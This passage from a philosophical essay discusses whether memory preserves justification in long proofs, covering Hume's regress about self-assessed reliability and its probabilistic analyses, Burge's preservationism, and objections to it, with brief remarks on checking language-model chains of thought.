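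If we drop the demand for a proof that memory is reliable, Locke's view sets a condition that ordinary provers can meet. To rely on an earlier result, a reasoner needs evidence that the work was done and that it was sound. A dated notebook may be enough to show that the work was done, but showing that it was sound takes more, such as having checked the lemma twice on different days. Neither Locke nor Chisholm wrote about machines, but the condition can be applied to a chain-of-thought. The line "p is even" shows that the model wrote it down, but it would read the same if the step had been wrong, so the model would still need evidence that the step was sound.

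## Hume on loss of confidence in long reasoning

Someone who remembers every line of a long proof may still have made a mistake in one of them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought this possibility leaves people less than certain of any long calculation, however good their memory is. His *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) contains three arguments about long reasoning, which readers often treat as one. They concern how conviction fades along a chain of inferences, how people make mistakes in applying reliable rules, and how people can doubt their own estimates of how reliable they are.

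### How conviction fades along a chain

Hume holds that to believe something is to have a lively idea of it. The liveliness comes from something a person perceives or remembers, such as dark clouds, and passes to what she infers from it, such as rain. Hume thinks a little of it is lost with each further inference. A long chain of inferences therefore convinces people less than a short one, "however infallible the connexion of each link may be esteem'd". A short argument that is only probable may even convince them more than a long one in which every step is conclusive.

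This is a claim about how arguments affect people, and it leaves open how good the arguments are. Hume compares the effect to the way an old memory persuades us less than a fresh one. He says that philosophers don't accept such differences as legitimate, because otherwise the same argument would be weaker a month later. He is discussing inferences from causes to effects, whereas a mathematical demonstration begins from ideas alone and so has no initial perception whose liveliness could fade. Applying the passage to mathematics therefore extends it, though readers of long proofs will probably recognise the experience.

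Ancient history looks like a counterexample. Millions of acts of telling, writing and copying connect Julius Caesar with a modern reader, yet Hume expects people to go on believing in Caesar for as long as scholarship and printing continue. He says this is because the links are nearly all of the same kind. Printers and copyists produce each edition from an earlier one, and "after we know one, we know all of them", so the reader doesn't consider each link separately. If the links were all different and she had to think about each of them, Hume says, she would have no belief left by the end.

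By Hume's account, a sum of a thousand numbers should convince people more than a thousand-line proof, because every addition resembles the last. That may be how people feel, but steps aren't more reliable because they are similar. A copyist can make a mistake on page 900 just as he can on page 9. Hume's explanation works only if the copying is reliable, as he more or less admits. He mentions a well-known argument against Christianity that treats each link in a chain of testimony as merely probable, and concedes that if this view were right, all history would eventually stop being convincing.

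### Infallible rules and fallible people

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume writes that the rules of mathematics are infallible but that people sometimes misapply them. He therefore treats reason as "a kind of cause" that naturally produces truth, though other causes can interfere with it. In his view, people should judge how far to trust their reasoning by how often it has misled them and how complicated the question is. He concludes that all knowledge "degenerates into probability".

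Hume gives two examples from ordinary practice. No mathematician fully trusts a proof he has just discovered. His confidence grows each time he goes over it, grows more when his friends approve of it, and is greatest when the whole learned world accepts it. Merchants don't rely only on their accountants' skill, but also lay out their accounts in a way that gives extra security. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, takes this to mean that the accounts have built-in cross-checks. In a table of sales, for instance, the row totals and the column totals must add up to the same figure.

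Descartes also told provers to go over their steps repeatedly, but he wanted them to end up seeing the whole proof at once. For Hume, going over a proof again adds evidence that it contains no mistake. How much evidence it adds depends on whether the prover would notice a mistake the second time. The student who "proved" that √4 is irrational would probably have repeated her error on every pass, so a friend's approval would have been better evidence than another twenty readings.

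Hume then argues that even the simplest sums are only probable. Everyone agrees that people can't be certain of a long addition. If they shorten it one number at a time, they eventually reach the addition of two single numbers, and at no point does probability turn into knowledge. Mattey identifies this as a version of the heap paradox, and the reasoning is as unreliable here as it is when applied to heaps of beans. Hume also argues that if each single addition were certain, the total would be certain too, "unless the whole can be different from all its parts".

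This is a better argument, but it leaves out memory. Someone can do every addition correctly, and be certain of each one, yet still get the total wrong because she skipped a number or forgot a carried digit. So "2 + 2 = 4" may be certain even though no long sum is. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, also allows that Hume's argument may not apply to truths that people grasp immediately, but accepts it for calculations in which people know they have made mistakes before.

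### Multiplying the reliabilities

Hume says that the risk of error grows with the length of the accounts, but gives no formula. The usual one today assumes that mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. If r₁ is the chance that the first step is right, r₂ the chance that the second is right, and so on, the chance R that all n steps are right is their product:

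R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, a ten-step proof has about a 90% chance of being free of mistakes. The chance falls to about 37% for a hundred steps and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. To have a 90% chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake, a prover would need an error rate of no more than about one step in 9,500.

Real mistakes are often not independent. If a prover makes nearly all her mistakes on days when she is tired, some of her proofs will contain many and most will contain none. In the extreme case, where a hundred steps are either all right or all wrong, the whole proof is as reliable as one step, at 0.99. The product is also the chance that the proof is sound, which is usually lower than the chance that its conclusion is true. Two slips in a sum can cancel, and mathematicians have often repaired a faulty proof of a true theorem.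 Whether people or language models have error rates like these, and how much checking reduces them, are empirical questions.

Fading conviction is separate from the product rule. If every link in a chain is infallible, the rule gives R = 1 at any length, but Hume thinks people will still find the conclusion less convincing than they would have after one step.

### Estimates of estimates

Millican illustrates Hume's advice about fallibility with a quadratic equation. If someone will lose $1,000 if her solution is wrong, and her records show that she gets 95% of such equations right, she should be willing to pay about $50 to insure against a mistake.

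But her estimate of 95% is also a judgment, and it could be wrong. Hume claims that reason obliges her to ask how well she estimates her own reliability, then how well she can judge that ability, and so on without end. He thinks each answer must weaken her original belief a little, even if the answer is favourable, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability". This regress threatens short arguments as much as long ones, because it adds judgments about the reasoner rather than steps to the proof.

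Philosophers who put the regress into numbers have usually multiplied probabilities. Let A be the statement that a sum has a certain total, B the judgment that A is probably true, C the judgment that B is probably true, and so on. P(A|B) is the probability of A if B is true. On the usual reading, P(A) is the product P(A|B) × P(B|C) × P(C|D) and so on. If every factor is 0.99, the product falls to about 0.37 after a hundred factors and approaches zero as more are added. The reliability of a long proof falls in exactly the same way as steps are added, so the two declines are easy to confuse.

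Charles Peirce and W. V. Quine, among others, objected that an endless product of numbers below 1 need not be zero. For example, (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × ... equals 1/2. But the product stays above zero only when the doubts (here 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ...) shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and nothing in Hume's text suggests he had such a case in mind.

### A missing term

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, find a more basic mistake. They imagine a mathematician called Maurice who adds the first thousand whole numbers by hand and gets 500,500. The product leaves out the possibility that his total is right although his good opinion of his own reliability is wrong. The correct formula, the rule of total probability, covers both cases:

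P(A) = P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not-B)P(not-B)

The same formula gives P(B) in terms of C, P(C) in terms of D, and so on. Suppose the two conditional probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5 at every level. If Maurice is sure of B, P(A) is 0.99. If he doubts B but is sure of C, P(B) drops to 0.99, and P(A) becomes 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.9851. With one more level of doubt, P(A) is 0.9827.

With repeated doubt, the probability approaches the value x that another round would leave unchanged. This value satisfies x = 0.99x + 0.5(1 − x), so 0.51x = 0.5, and x is about 0.98. If the second conditional probability is 0 instead of 0.5, the equation becomes x = 0.99x, whose only solution is 0.

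| Levels of judgment | P(A) with 0.99 and 0.5 | P(A) with 0.99 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 |
| 2 | 0.9851 | 0.9801 |
| 3 | 0.9827 | 0.9703 |
| 10 | 0.9804 | 0.9044 |
| 100 | 0.9804 | 0.3660 |
| No end | 0.9804 | 0 |

If the two conditional probabilities are α and β, the final value is β/(1 − α + β). Atkinson and Peijnenburg use 0.9 and 0.5 as an example, which gives 5/6. Further doubt can even raise Maurice's confidence. If the conditional probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3 and Maurice is undecided about the highest judgment he considers, P(A) rises from 0.55 towards 0.6 as he adds levels. Atkinson and Peijnenburg conclude that the effect of each further doubt shrinks to nothing in Hume's regress. With 0.99 and 0.5, each correction is about half the size of the one before. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, suggest that Hume confused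 this shrinking effect with a shrinking probability.

The result therefore depends heavily on β, the chance that a judgment is true when the judgment about it is false. If B is the claim that Maurice made no slip, β is close to zero, because a slip usually makes a sum wrong. At higher levels a value near zero is implausible, because Maurice may have miscounted his past successes and still have made no slip today. His confidence would vanish completely only if β were zero at every level, so the repair seems to counter Hume's argument as it is usually read.

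However, Millican doubts this reading. When Hume weighs evidence, he subtracts the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones, so evenly balanced evidence has no force. "Nothing" then means having no opinion, which on the modern scale is a probability of 0.5. Millican contrasts a bet on a series of horses, all of which must win, with a message passed down a line of people. Adding horses makes the bet almost certain to lose, whereas adding people only makes the message worthless as evidence.

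The rule of total probability allows this second outcome. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no" and each person in the line accidentally reverses it 1% of the time. The two conditional probabilities are then 0.99 and 0.01, and the formula gives exactly 0.5. Hume would be right if self-assessments worked like this, but the comparison is poor because misjudging her own reliability does not reverse a person's answer to the equation.

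### Whether reason requires the regress

Hume has had many defenders since the 1980s. Ted Morris, whom Millican quotes, argues that a reflective person can't stop after assessing her own reliability once without being dogmatic, unless she can show that such assessments are infallible. Others suggest that the repeated doubts widen her margin of error without changing her best estimate. Millican replies that this doesn't fit Hume's view of probabilities as definite degrees of belief.

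Thomas Reid had already objected that a favourable assessment of one's own judgment ought to strengthen it. If the woman with the quadratic equation rechecks her records and finds that she was right 97% of the time rather than 95%, she has no reason to become less confident in her solution. So Hume needed an argument that every new assessment weakens the belief, and he didn't give one.

Millican's main objection is that a reasoner isn't rationally required to keep assessing her own assessments. If she worries about the 95% figure, the obvious thing to do is count again, not assess her talent for counting. Assessing that talent helps only if she has evidence about it. Suppose she has often estimated her accuracy and later learned that her estimates were three percentage points too high. She should then lower 95% to 92% and perhaps pay more for the insurance, but she should still give the same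 solution to the equation. Hardly anyone has a record of how well they make such corrections, and by the fifth level she would only be guessing.

This answers Morris, since stopping when there is no more evidence isn't arbitrary. Hume's own advice also counts against his argument. He told people to judge a way of reasoning by its past results, and endless self-doubt would make this woman give up solutions that are right more than nine times out of ten.

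LoLordo (2000), in *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, defends Hume by tying the regress to his account of fading conviction. On her reading, someone who sees clouds and expects rain inserts more thoughts between the clouds and the rain, rather than stacking up judgments about probabilities. They might think that they have usually been right about clouds, and then that they are usually right about how often they have been right. These thoughts lengthen the chain, so the idea of rain gets fainter even if every one of them is reassuring.

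This answers Reid's objection, but it makes the regress a description of what happens in people's minds, and as Millican points out, most people feel no urge to insert these thoughts. LoLordo replies that people who want certainty and start checking themselves will never get it this way, so they never have a reason to stop. But someone who notices that checking takes her further from certainty has a very good reason to stop.

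### How nature stops the regress

Hume did not expect his argument to make anyone give up their beliefs. He writes that nature has "determin'd us to judge as well as to breathe and feel". After one or two rounds of self-assessment, the mind is straining and its ideas are faint, so further doubts hardly affect what a person believes. The same weakness that makes people less convinced by long chains of sound reasoning protects them from sceptical reasoning. Hume takes this as support for his theory that belief belongs more to feeling than to thought. He argues that if belief were purely a matter of thought, the repeated doubts would have destroyed it.

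Hume's appeal to nature explains why people keep their beliefs, but doesn't show that they are right to. A student who believes that √4 is irrational will also tire of doubting herself, so her belief survives for the same reason as a good mathematician's. Hume had to appeal to nature because he could find no error in the regress. If Millican is right that the regress contains an error, the mathematician has better grounds for her confidence than being too tired to keep doubting.

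Hume left the regress out of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he recommends starting from clear principles, advancing carefully and reviewing one's conclusions often. Millican infers that Hume had come to see the flaw in the regress. Qu, in *Hume's Regulative Epistemology in the Enquiry*, finds that the later book gives more practical guidance than the earlier one on how to reason wisely. Millican's inference is plausible but not certain, because Hume never said he had changed his mind about the regress and described the later book as a shorter, simpler version of the earlier one.

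Hume's point about the mathematician and the merchant still stands without the regress. Adding steps to a chain can never raise the product of their reliabilities, so staying confident in a long chain requires evidence besides its steps. Maurice could pair 1 with 1,000, 2 with 999, and so on, to get 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001. The total is again 500,500, and the two methods would be unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. He could also rely on his record with similar sums, or on colleagues who have done the same sum.

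None of this requires Maurice to see the whole calculation at once, as Descartes wanted, or even to remember having done it. A user could therefore hold a language model's chain-of-thought to the same standard, though Hume had only people in mind. She could compare the model's answer with one from a different method, or find out how often the model has been right about similar problems. If the chain-of-thought ends with "this checks out", she should trust that statement only as far as similar statements have accompanied right answers in the past.

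## Burge and the view that memory preserves justification

Tyler Burge agrees with Chisholm that a person needs memory to follow a long proof, but denies that she therefore needs premises about her memory. Burge opens *Content Preservation* with the same passage Chisholm discusses, in which Descartes compares a long deduction to a chain. He sets aside whether knowledge gained through a long deduction is certain, as Descartes thought, and defends only the claim that it is demonstrative and a priori.

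Giving up certainty makes the claim much easier to defend, since a priori justification can go wrong. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that for Burge, evidence from the senses can also count against an a priori belief without being part of its support. If a prover learns that she had a high fever when she worked on line 40, she has reason to doubt that line, but her original grounds for it were still mathematical. So the fact that people misremember lemmas does not refute Burge, although it was a serious problem for the idea that Descartes's God guarantees memory.

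### Relying on memory without premises about it

Burge holds that memory supplies the propositions that serve as links in a proof. He writes that memory preserves these propositions "together with their judgmental force" (quoted in Christensen and Kornblith, 1997, *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*). In his view, the prover keeps a lemma as something she has judged to be true, not as a sentence that happens to come to mind, and memory adds no propositions about itself, the prover or past events.

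Suppose the prover no longer has the lemma's proof in mind when she concludes, at line 6 of the √2 proof, that q is even. On Locke's and Chisholm's accounts, her argument starts with a premise about her own past: "I remember proving that odd numbers have odd squares, so they do; q² is even; so q is even." On Burge's account, it starts with the lemma itself: "Odd numbers have odd squares; q² is even; so q is even." Her memory has to work properly either way, but Burge does not count it as part of her evidence.

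Matthen, in *Is Memory Preservation?*, compares this with relying on a rule of logic, which can govern an argument without being one of its premises. The √2 proof works by contradiction, for example, but none of its seven lines states that proof by contradiction is valid.

Burge's main argument is that all reasoning takes time. Even someone who reasons from two premises has to remember one while she considers the other, and her memory could fail. If the mere possibility of failure meant she needed a premise about her memory, every piece of reasoning would need one. Burge finds this unacceptable. Nobody could then work anything out by purely mathematical reasoning, and the prover would have to remember the added premises too, which is how the regress at line 900 began. He concludes that people can use memory in their reasoning without using premises about it.

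A defender of Chisholm could reply that very short arguments don't depend on memory in the relevant sense. Matthen observes that when he says his own name, he is still aware of the first sound as he makes the last one, and suggests that grasping a proof may sometimes be like this. But even the seven-line proof takes much longer than saying a name, so this reply would leave very little mathematics a priori. The defender would also have to explain why a lemma needs a premise about memory after two minutes but not after two seconds, since memory plays the same role in both cases and is just more likely to fail over the longer time.

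### Reasons and entitlements

If the prover has no argument that her memory is reliable, she may seem to be just assuming that it is. Burge's answer distinguishes two kinds of warrant, his general term for good epistemic standing. A justification, in his narrow sense, is a warrant that consists of reasons. An entitlement is a warrant that the believer need not understand or even have access to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* quotes his remark that "the unsophisticated are entitled to rely on their perceptual beliefs". A small child who sees a dog is entitled to believe that one is there, although she couldn't explain why anyone should trust their eyes. Burge thinks that people are likewise entitled to rely on their memory, other things being equal.

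This doesn't allow people to believe whatever they like, because an entitlement requires, as Graham explains, a competence that is reliable when it functions normally in normal conditions. The believer doesn't have to show that the competence is reliable. According to the encyclopedia, Burge also holds that no entitlement consists purely in reliability.

According to Graham, by 2011 Burge based the distinction on whether reasons play any part in supporting the belief, and no longer on whether the believer has access to her reasons.

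The prover has both kinds of warrant at line 6. She has a justification for "q is even" because she infers it from the lemma and the fact that q² is even, and she understands why it follows. She also has an entitlement to rely on her memory of the lemma, but this entitlement gives the conclusion no extra support. In Graham's account of Burge's view, all the support comes from the premises and the inference, and memory only allows that support to reach the conclusion.

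Burge gives another example of something that helps a reasoner without supporting her conclusion. A student may need a diagram to follow a geometrical proof, but her reason for believing the theorem is the proof, not the sight of the diagram. Christensen and Kornblith, who reject much else in Burge's article, point out that she would be no less justified if she had hallucinated the diagram. Memory likewise adds no evidence for the lemma, but unlike the diagram, it has to be accurate. The student could misread the diagram and still understand the theorem, whereas a prover who misremembers the lemma loses her support for line 6.

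### Three kinds of memory

In later work, Burge distinguishes three kinds of memory, which the encyclopedia illustrates. Experiential memory is memory of something a person did or went through, from her own perspective, such as blowing out the candles at her fourteenth birthday party. Substantive content memory is recalling a fact without having experienced it, such as that the United States tried at least a dozen times to assassinate Fidel Castro. These two roughly match what are more usually called episodic and semantic memory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* explains. Purely preservative memory keeps a content for later use, along with its warrant and the person's attitude to it.

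A prover may use all of these. She may picture the café where she proved the lemma, recall that other mathematicians knew it long before her, or simply go on using it at line 6. Only the last is purely preservative. Burge's *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997) allows that preservative memory can be conscious or unconscious, so she can be aware of the lemma while she uses it. The distinction depends on whether she uses the lemma itself or uses a fact about her past as evidence for it. If she wonders whether she proved it and reassures herself by thinking of the café, she makes what Burge calls a substantive use of memory, and her support for the theorem then includes an empirical claim about last week.

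### Holding the √2 proof in place

Burge does not discuss the √2 proof, but applying his account to it shows that the prover has to remember more than a list of sentences. She has no warrant for line 1 and doesn't believe it, since she is trying to refute it, so she has to remember it as a supposition. If she came to treat it as an established fact, she would have no reason to reject it at line 7.

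In line 3, she concludes that p is even. She has warrant only for the conditional claim that p is even if line 1 is true. But she proved the lemma behind line 3 without assuming line 1, so she can go on believing the lemma after the proof is over.

At line 6, she needs the lemma again, with whatever warrant its proof gave her. If she remembered the words "odd numbers have odd squares" but no longer believed them, she could not use them to conclude anything about q.

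At line 7, she derives a contradiction from "no common factor" (line 1), "p is even" (line 3) and "q is even" (line 6). Because she remembers that line 1 was a supposition, she rejects it and concludes that √2 is irrational. Someone who had forgotten this would still see the contradiction, but might reject the lemma instead. None of the seven lines mentions the prover, and on Burge's account her support for the conclusion doesn't need to mention her either.

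### Preservationism

Many philosophers hold a similar view about beliefs in general, which Frise (2016) defines in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*. According to preservationism, if a person formed a justified belief that p at time t1 and retains a belief that p in memory until a later time t2, her belief is "prima facie justified (via memory)" at t2. "Justified" has its usual broad meaning here, which covers entitlements as well as reasons. "Prima facie" means that the belief is justified unless she has a defeater, a reason not to hold it.

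If a prover justifiably came to believe the lemma on Monday (t1) and still believes it on Friday (t2), she is prima facie justified on Friday, even if she has forgotten the proof and that she ever proved the lemma. Frise lists Burge, Alvin Goldman and Gilbert Harman among the advocates of preservationism. He aims to challenge the view, which he describes as an orthodoxy that had gone unchallenged for over forty years.

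Burge claims more than this definition requires. Matthen quotes him as saying that people who make inferences presuppose that they can reuse an earlier step "with unchanged warrant". Preservationists disagree about how much justification a belief keeps. According to Frise, David Owens thinks that a belief keeps at least as much as it started with, while Michael Huemer thinks that the justification eventually weakens.

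The definition also leaves open whether the preserved justification is a priori. Graham reports Burge's view that purely preservative memory keeps an a priori warrant a priori and an empirical warrant empirical. This solves the puzzle about my neighbour's breakfast. His belief that he had cereal rests on memory, but it is still empirical because its original warrant came from seeing and tasting. The prover's belief in her lemma also rests on memory, but it is a priori because its original warrant was a proof.

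Preservationism is the view that a justified belief in memory stays justified. It does not imply what Frise calls anti-generativism, the view that memory never generates justification, so any justification it gives someone must first have come from another source. Bernecker (2010), for example, argues in *Précis of memory* that memory is a generative source of justification, and Frise counts him as a preservationist.

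Some philosophers also hold that unjustified beliefs stay unjustified, but preservationism does not imply this. It therefore does not settle whether the student who carelessly "proved" that √4 is irrational could later be justified in believing it, because her belief was not justified in the first place.

### What preservationism explains

At any given moment, a person is not thinking about most of her beliefs, and her present experience supports few of them. While a mathematician is cooking dinner, nothing she sees or smells is evidence that √2 is irrational. Frise calls this the problem of stored beliefs. If nothing justifies them, most of what people believe is unjustified. Preservationists answer that these beliefs are justified because they were justified when the person formed them and she has kept them.

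A person can also have a belief in mind but no longer have the evidence for it. Frise believes that fainting goats exist but can't recall how he learned about them. This is the problem of forgotten evidence, and preservationists give the same answer to it.

Locke required the mathematician to remember at least that she had once proved the theorem. Preservationists, who require less, would say that Newton was justified in believing a proposition in his book even if he had forgotten working it out, as long as he had never stopped believing it. Their view fits ordinary knowledge better, because hardly anyone remembers learning that Paris is the capital of France.

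A simpler solution to both problems would count any belief as justified as long as the believer is aware of nothing against it, but it would let people gain justification by forgetting. Suppose a student reads in her textbook that 41 × 43 = 1,763. A friend then tells her that 1,763 is prime, and she ignores the textbook and believes him. A year later, she has forgotten what the textbook said but still thinks 1,763 is prime. It would be odd if she were now justified just because she has forgotten the evidence against her belief. Frise calls this the problem of forgotten defeat. Preservationism avoids it because it applies only to beliefs that were justified, all things considered, when the person formed them. Philosophers disagree about whether forgotten defeat is a problem, but according to Frise nearly all preservationists think it is.

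### Why rival theories can accept it

Philosophers who disagree about what justification is can still agree on preservationism. Reliabilists such as Goldman hold that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the processes behind it are. Memory can't turn false beliefs into true ones, so they require only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that it typically yields true beliefs when given true ones. They also hold that a justified belief stays justified if a conditionally reliable process sustains it. For a reliabilist, then, preservationism is true only because human memory happens to be conditionally reliable. It would be false of people whose memories routinely distorted what they had learned.

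Epistemic conservatives such as Harman and Matthew McGrath hold that simply having a belief gives a person some justification for keeping it. If she believed the lemma a moment ago, she has some justification for believing it now, even if her memory is unreliable. But on this view, the student who believes that √4 is irrational also has some justification for that belief.

Frise treats reliabilism as a typical externalist theory and epistemic conservatism as a typical internalist one. Internalists hold, roughly, that only a person's own mental life affects whether her beliefs are justified, and externalists deny this. Since preservationism follows from theories on both sides, it doesn't depend on either. Goldman finds preservationism more obvious than reliabilism and uses it to argue for reliabilism.

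But conservatism supports less than Burge needs. If believing the lemma is what justifies keeping it, someone who proved it is no more justified in keeping it than someone who guessed it. Burge's view fits better with reliabilism, because both rely on competences that work well whether or not the person can show that they do.

Stricter internalists, who share the assumptions under which Chisholm would be right, can't accept preservationism, because they hold that a prover who forgets her proof loses her justification. *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* allows that Burge may be right from his own externalist perspective, and leaves the question open.

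### Burge's change of mind about testimony

In 1993, Burge wrote that hearing someone's words can let a proposition pass from one mind to another, much as purely preservative memory keeps it from one time to another. Graham gives the example of Sally, who knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick. On Burge's original view, Rick could then know this a priori too. Rick has to hear the words, but Burge thought that hearing them only triggered Rick's understanding and did not support his belief. Burge also wrote that most people once knew the Pythagorean theorem a priori from being told it, without knowing a proof.

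By 2011, Burge had given up this view, which the encyclopedia reports he came to see as a large mistake. He now thought that perceiving words accurately is part of what makes people reliable at understanding each other. Rick's warrant therefore depends on his senses and is empirical, though Burge calls such warrants "barely empirical".

This change doesn't affect the claim about memory. Rick has to find out by perception that someone has asserted that 65,537 is prime, whereas a prover who keeps her own lemma in mind doesn't have to find out anything of this kind. Graham reports that Burge still thinks preservative memory only preserves the support of the premises and adds none of its own. Critics such as Christensen and Kornblith reject this too, arguing that recall draws on background beliefs that often come from experience. Burge also still holds that people are entitled to believe what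 others tell them without first showing that speakers are generally trustworthy.

Burge was writing about other people's words, but his change of mind also matters for provers who use notes. Suppose a prover has forgotten line 3, reads "p is even" in her notes and accepts it without deriving it again. She relies on her eyes much as Rick relies on his ears, so by Burge's later standard her warrant is at least barely empirical. If she derives line 3 again after reading it, her eyes have only helped her, as they help someone who looks at a geometrical diagram. Hardly anyone gets through a thousand-line proof without notes, so purely a priori knowledge of such theorems may be rare. But provers who use notes need not be less justified, because an empirical warrant can be very strong.

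### The conditions for preservation

If Burge is right, a prover can use an earlier step without an argument about her memory as long as she had a warrant for the step when she accepted it, its content hasn't changed, she has remained committed to it, and she has no defeater.

Memory can't make up for a missing warrant. The student with the faulty √4 proof may remember her bad step perfectly for years, but she never had a warrant for it for memory to preserve. Dokic (2001), in *Is Memory Purely Preservative?*, notes that when memory faithfully preserves misinformation acquired through perception, the fault lies in the perception, and in the same way the student's error lies in her proof rather than in her memory of it.

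The content has to stay the same because a warrant for one proposition is not a warrant for another. The prover who dropped "x is not zero" from her lemma ended up with a different proposition, for which she had no warrant. Mathematics is in one way the easiest case, because nobody has to revise "7 + 5 = 12" as time passes, whereas Matthen had to revise his belief that the capital of the Federal Republic of Germany was Bonn. But "p is even" has no definite content on its own, because line 1 fixes what p is. If the prover carried this line over to another proof that also uses the letter p, the sentence would no longer have the same content.

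Dokic argues that a belief has to carry the information all the way from its source to the present memory, because a thought that someone merely had in mind might have come from a daydream. He quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who describes remembered knowledge as the original knowledge "maintained in being". The prover doesn't have to think about the lemma constantly, or even be able to recall it at once, since Dokic distinguishes having a name on the tip of one's tongue from having forgotten it. But if she forgets the lemma and later reads it in her notes, her old commitment has ended and her new belief needs its own warrant. She never believed line 1, but she has to go on supposing it until line 7.

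A defeater may be evidence that the lemma is false or that her grounds for it were bad, such as a colleague's report of a gap in its proof. If she hears about the gap on Wednesday and forgets it by Friday, her justification should not come back. So to be justified, she must have had no defeaters at any time since Monday, not just when she uses the lemma.

Defeaters can also concern her memory. If she has mixed up two lemmas several times today, she has a special reason to doubt her memory, and Burge agrees that she then needs premises about her memory. Before she uses the lemma from line 40 at line 900, she needs evidence that she is remembering the right one, or she has to prove it again.

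## Objections to the view that memory preserves justification

Burge's argument that all reasoning takes time shows at most that a prover can rely on memory until she reaches her conclusion. It leaves open what she may believe a year later. McGrath (2007) points out this gap in *Memory and epistemic conservatism* and adds that Burge closed it in 1997 by extending his claim to any belief a person retains. If a belief stayed rational only while a person kept the mental states that first made it rational, she would need new reasons as soon as she forgot the old ones, which is the result Burge most wanted to avoid.

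Most objections to preservationism concern beliefs that people have kept for years. Long proofs are an intermediate case, because a prover may use a lemma ten seconds or three weeks after proving it. An objection that applies only to beliefs with long-forgotten origins may not matter for a proof finished in an afternoon.

### Annie's theorem

Christensen and Kornblith imagine Annie, who believes the Pythagorean theorem. She may have seen a proof, taken her teacher's word for it, or believed another student after deciding that he wasn't lying, but she no longer knows which. She remembers the theorem and doesn't infer it from premises about her memory. Is her belief justified a priori?

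If Annie's remembered belief in the theorem isn't a priori, even if she once proved the theorem, then merely relying on memory can make a belief lose its a priori status, which Burge denies. If her belief is a priori however she learned the theorem, then so are her beliefs that she lives in Hinesburg and that George Washington was President, because she remembers those facts in the same way.

The remaining option is that whether her justification is a priori depends on how she learned the theorem. Christensen and Kornblith accept that this is consistent, but think many people will find it unattractive. On this view, two people could have the same beliefs, reasons, abilities and memories today, yet only one would have a priori justification, because she did the proof twenty years ago and the other trusted a student.

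This option fits Burge's view that purely preservative memory keeps whatever kind of warrant a belief began with. Annie's warrant therefore depends on what happened at school. That seems acceptable to anyone who already agrees that people can have warrants they can't access, since two beliefs can then seem the same to the person who holds them but differ in warrant because of how they were formed.

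In his reply, *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory*, Burge also rejects an assumption behind the objection. Christensen and Kornblith took him to equate the distinction between preservative and substantive memory with the distinction between the a priori and the empirical, but he says he doesn't. Someone who remembers thinking "I think, therefore I am" uses substantive memory, but her memory can contribute to an a priori justification because what she remembers is a piece of thinking. The premise "I remember proving this lemma" is also about a piece of thinking. If the same reasoning applies to it, Chisholm was too quick to conclude that such premises make a theorem's support empirical.

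In *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Malmgren (2006) offers a similar defence. Burge counts a warrant as a priori if it doesn't draw on the outer senses. A prover can know by introspection what she remembers, so her warrant can still be a priori in this sense if it relies on that knowledge. Anyone who thinks a priori justification must also be independent of introspection can't use this defence.

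Annie's case mainly concerns long-term belief, whereas a prover in the middle of a proof usually knows where her lines came from. The first option would affect the prover too, because Christensen and Kornblith see no difference in kind between Annie's use of memory and the use she would make of it in proving the theorem. But the first option would then make almost all mathematical reasoning empirical, which is a reason to reject it.

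### Sophie, Sam and the Vikings

Philosophers since Plato have compared memory to a wax tablet or a storehouse, where items may decay but otherwise stay the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Burge as a recent example. Christensen and Kornblith call this the "Hall of Records" view and argue that psychologists have shown it to be wrong. A person's interests and background beliefs affect what she takes in, keeps and recalls. A belief often survives because it fits with her other beliefs.

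In one example, Sophie believes that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. She formed this belief for good reasons but has forgotten them. She still remembers the fact only because it connects with many other things she learned in an excellent course on Viking society. Sam also formed the belief for good reasons that he has forgotten, but his other beliefs about the Vikings come from a crackpot's book, which claims that they invented the electric light bulb and discovered the polio vaccine. The book doesn't discuss who reached America first, but without the beliefs he took from it, Sam would have forgotten about the Vikings and Columbus long ago.

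Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's isn't. If they are right, whether a remembered belief is justified depends on the beliefs that sustain it. They infer that the kind of justification it has also depends on those beliefs. Suppose Annie proved the Pythagorean theorem at school, but would have forgotten it if she hadn't taken up carpentry and repeatedly found that a frame measuring three feet by four has a diagonal of five feet. By their reasoning, her justification is now partly empirical.

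They don't claim that every remembered theorem is like this, and they concede that a priori reasoning over time is possible in principle. They say that how much of it people manage in practice is a hard empirical question, because nobody can easily observe which of their beliefs support which others.

The argument depends largely on the verdict about Sam, which a preservationist can dispute. One belief can help a person retain another without justifying it. Some people remember that √2 is about 1.414 by counting the letters in each word of "I wish I knew", and nobody thinks this phrase is evidence about √2. If the crackpot's book merely keeps Sam thinking about the Vikings, his original justification seems intact. It would be different if he now believed that the Vikings came first *because* people with electric light could surely cross an ocean. The example is hard to judge because Christensen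 and Kornblith describe the connections between Sam's beliefs as inferential, but also stipulate that he relies on memory and not on those other beliefs.

They consider the reply that Sam has some justification from memory, which his silly beliefs then undermine. They answer that nothing in the book casts doubt on the claim about Columbus or on Sam's memory. Burge's *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* suggests a different way this could happen. He allows that a person's bad reasons for a belief may sometimes override her entitlement to it, perhaps because she can cite the reasons but not the entitlement. This could explain why Sam seems unjustified without counting Sophie's course as part of her evidence, but the explanation works only if Sam treats the book as a reason.

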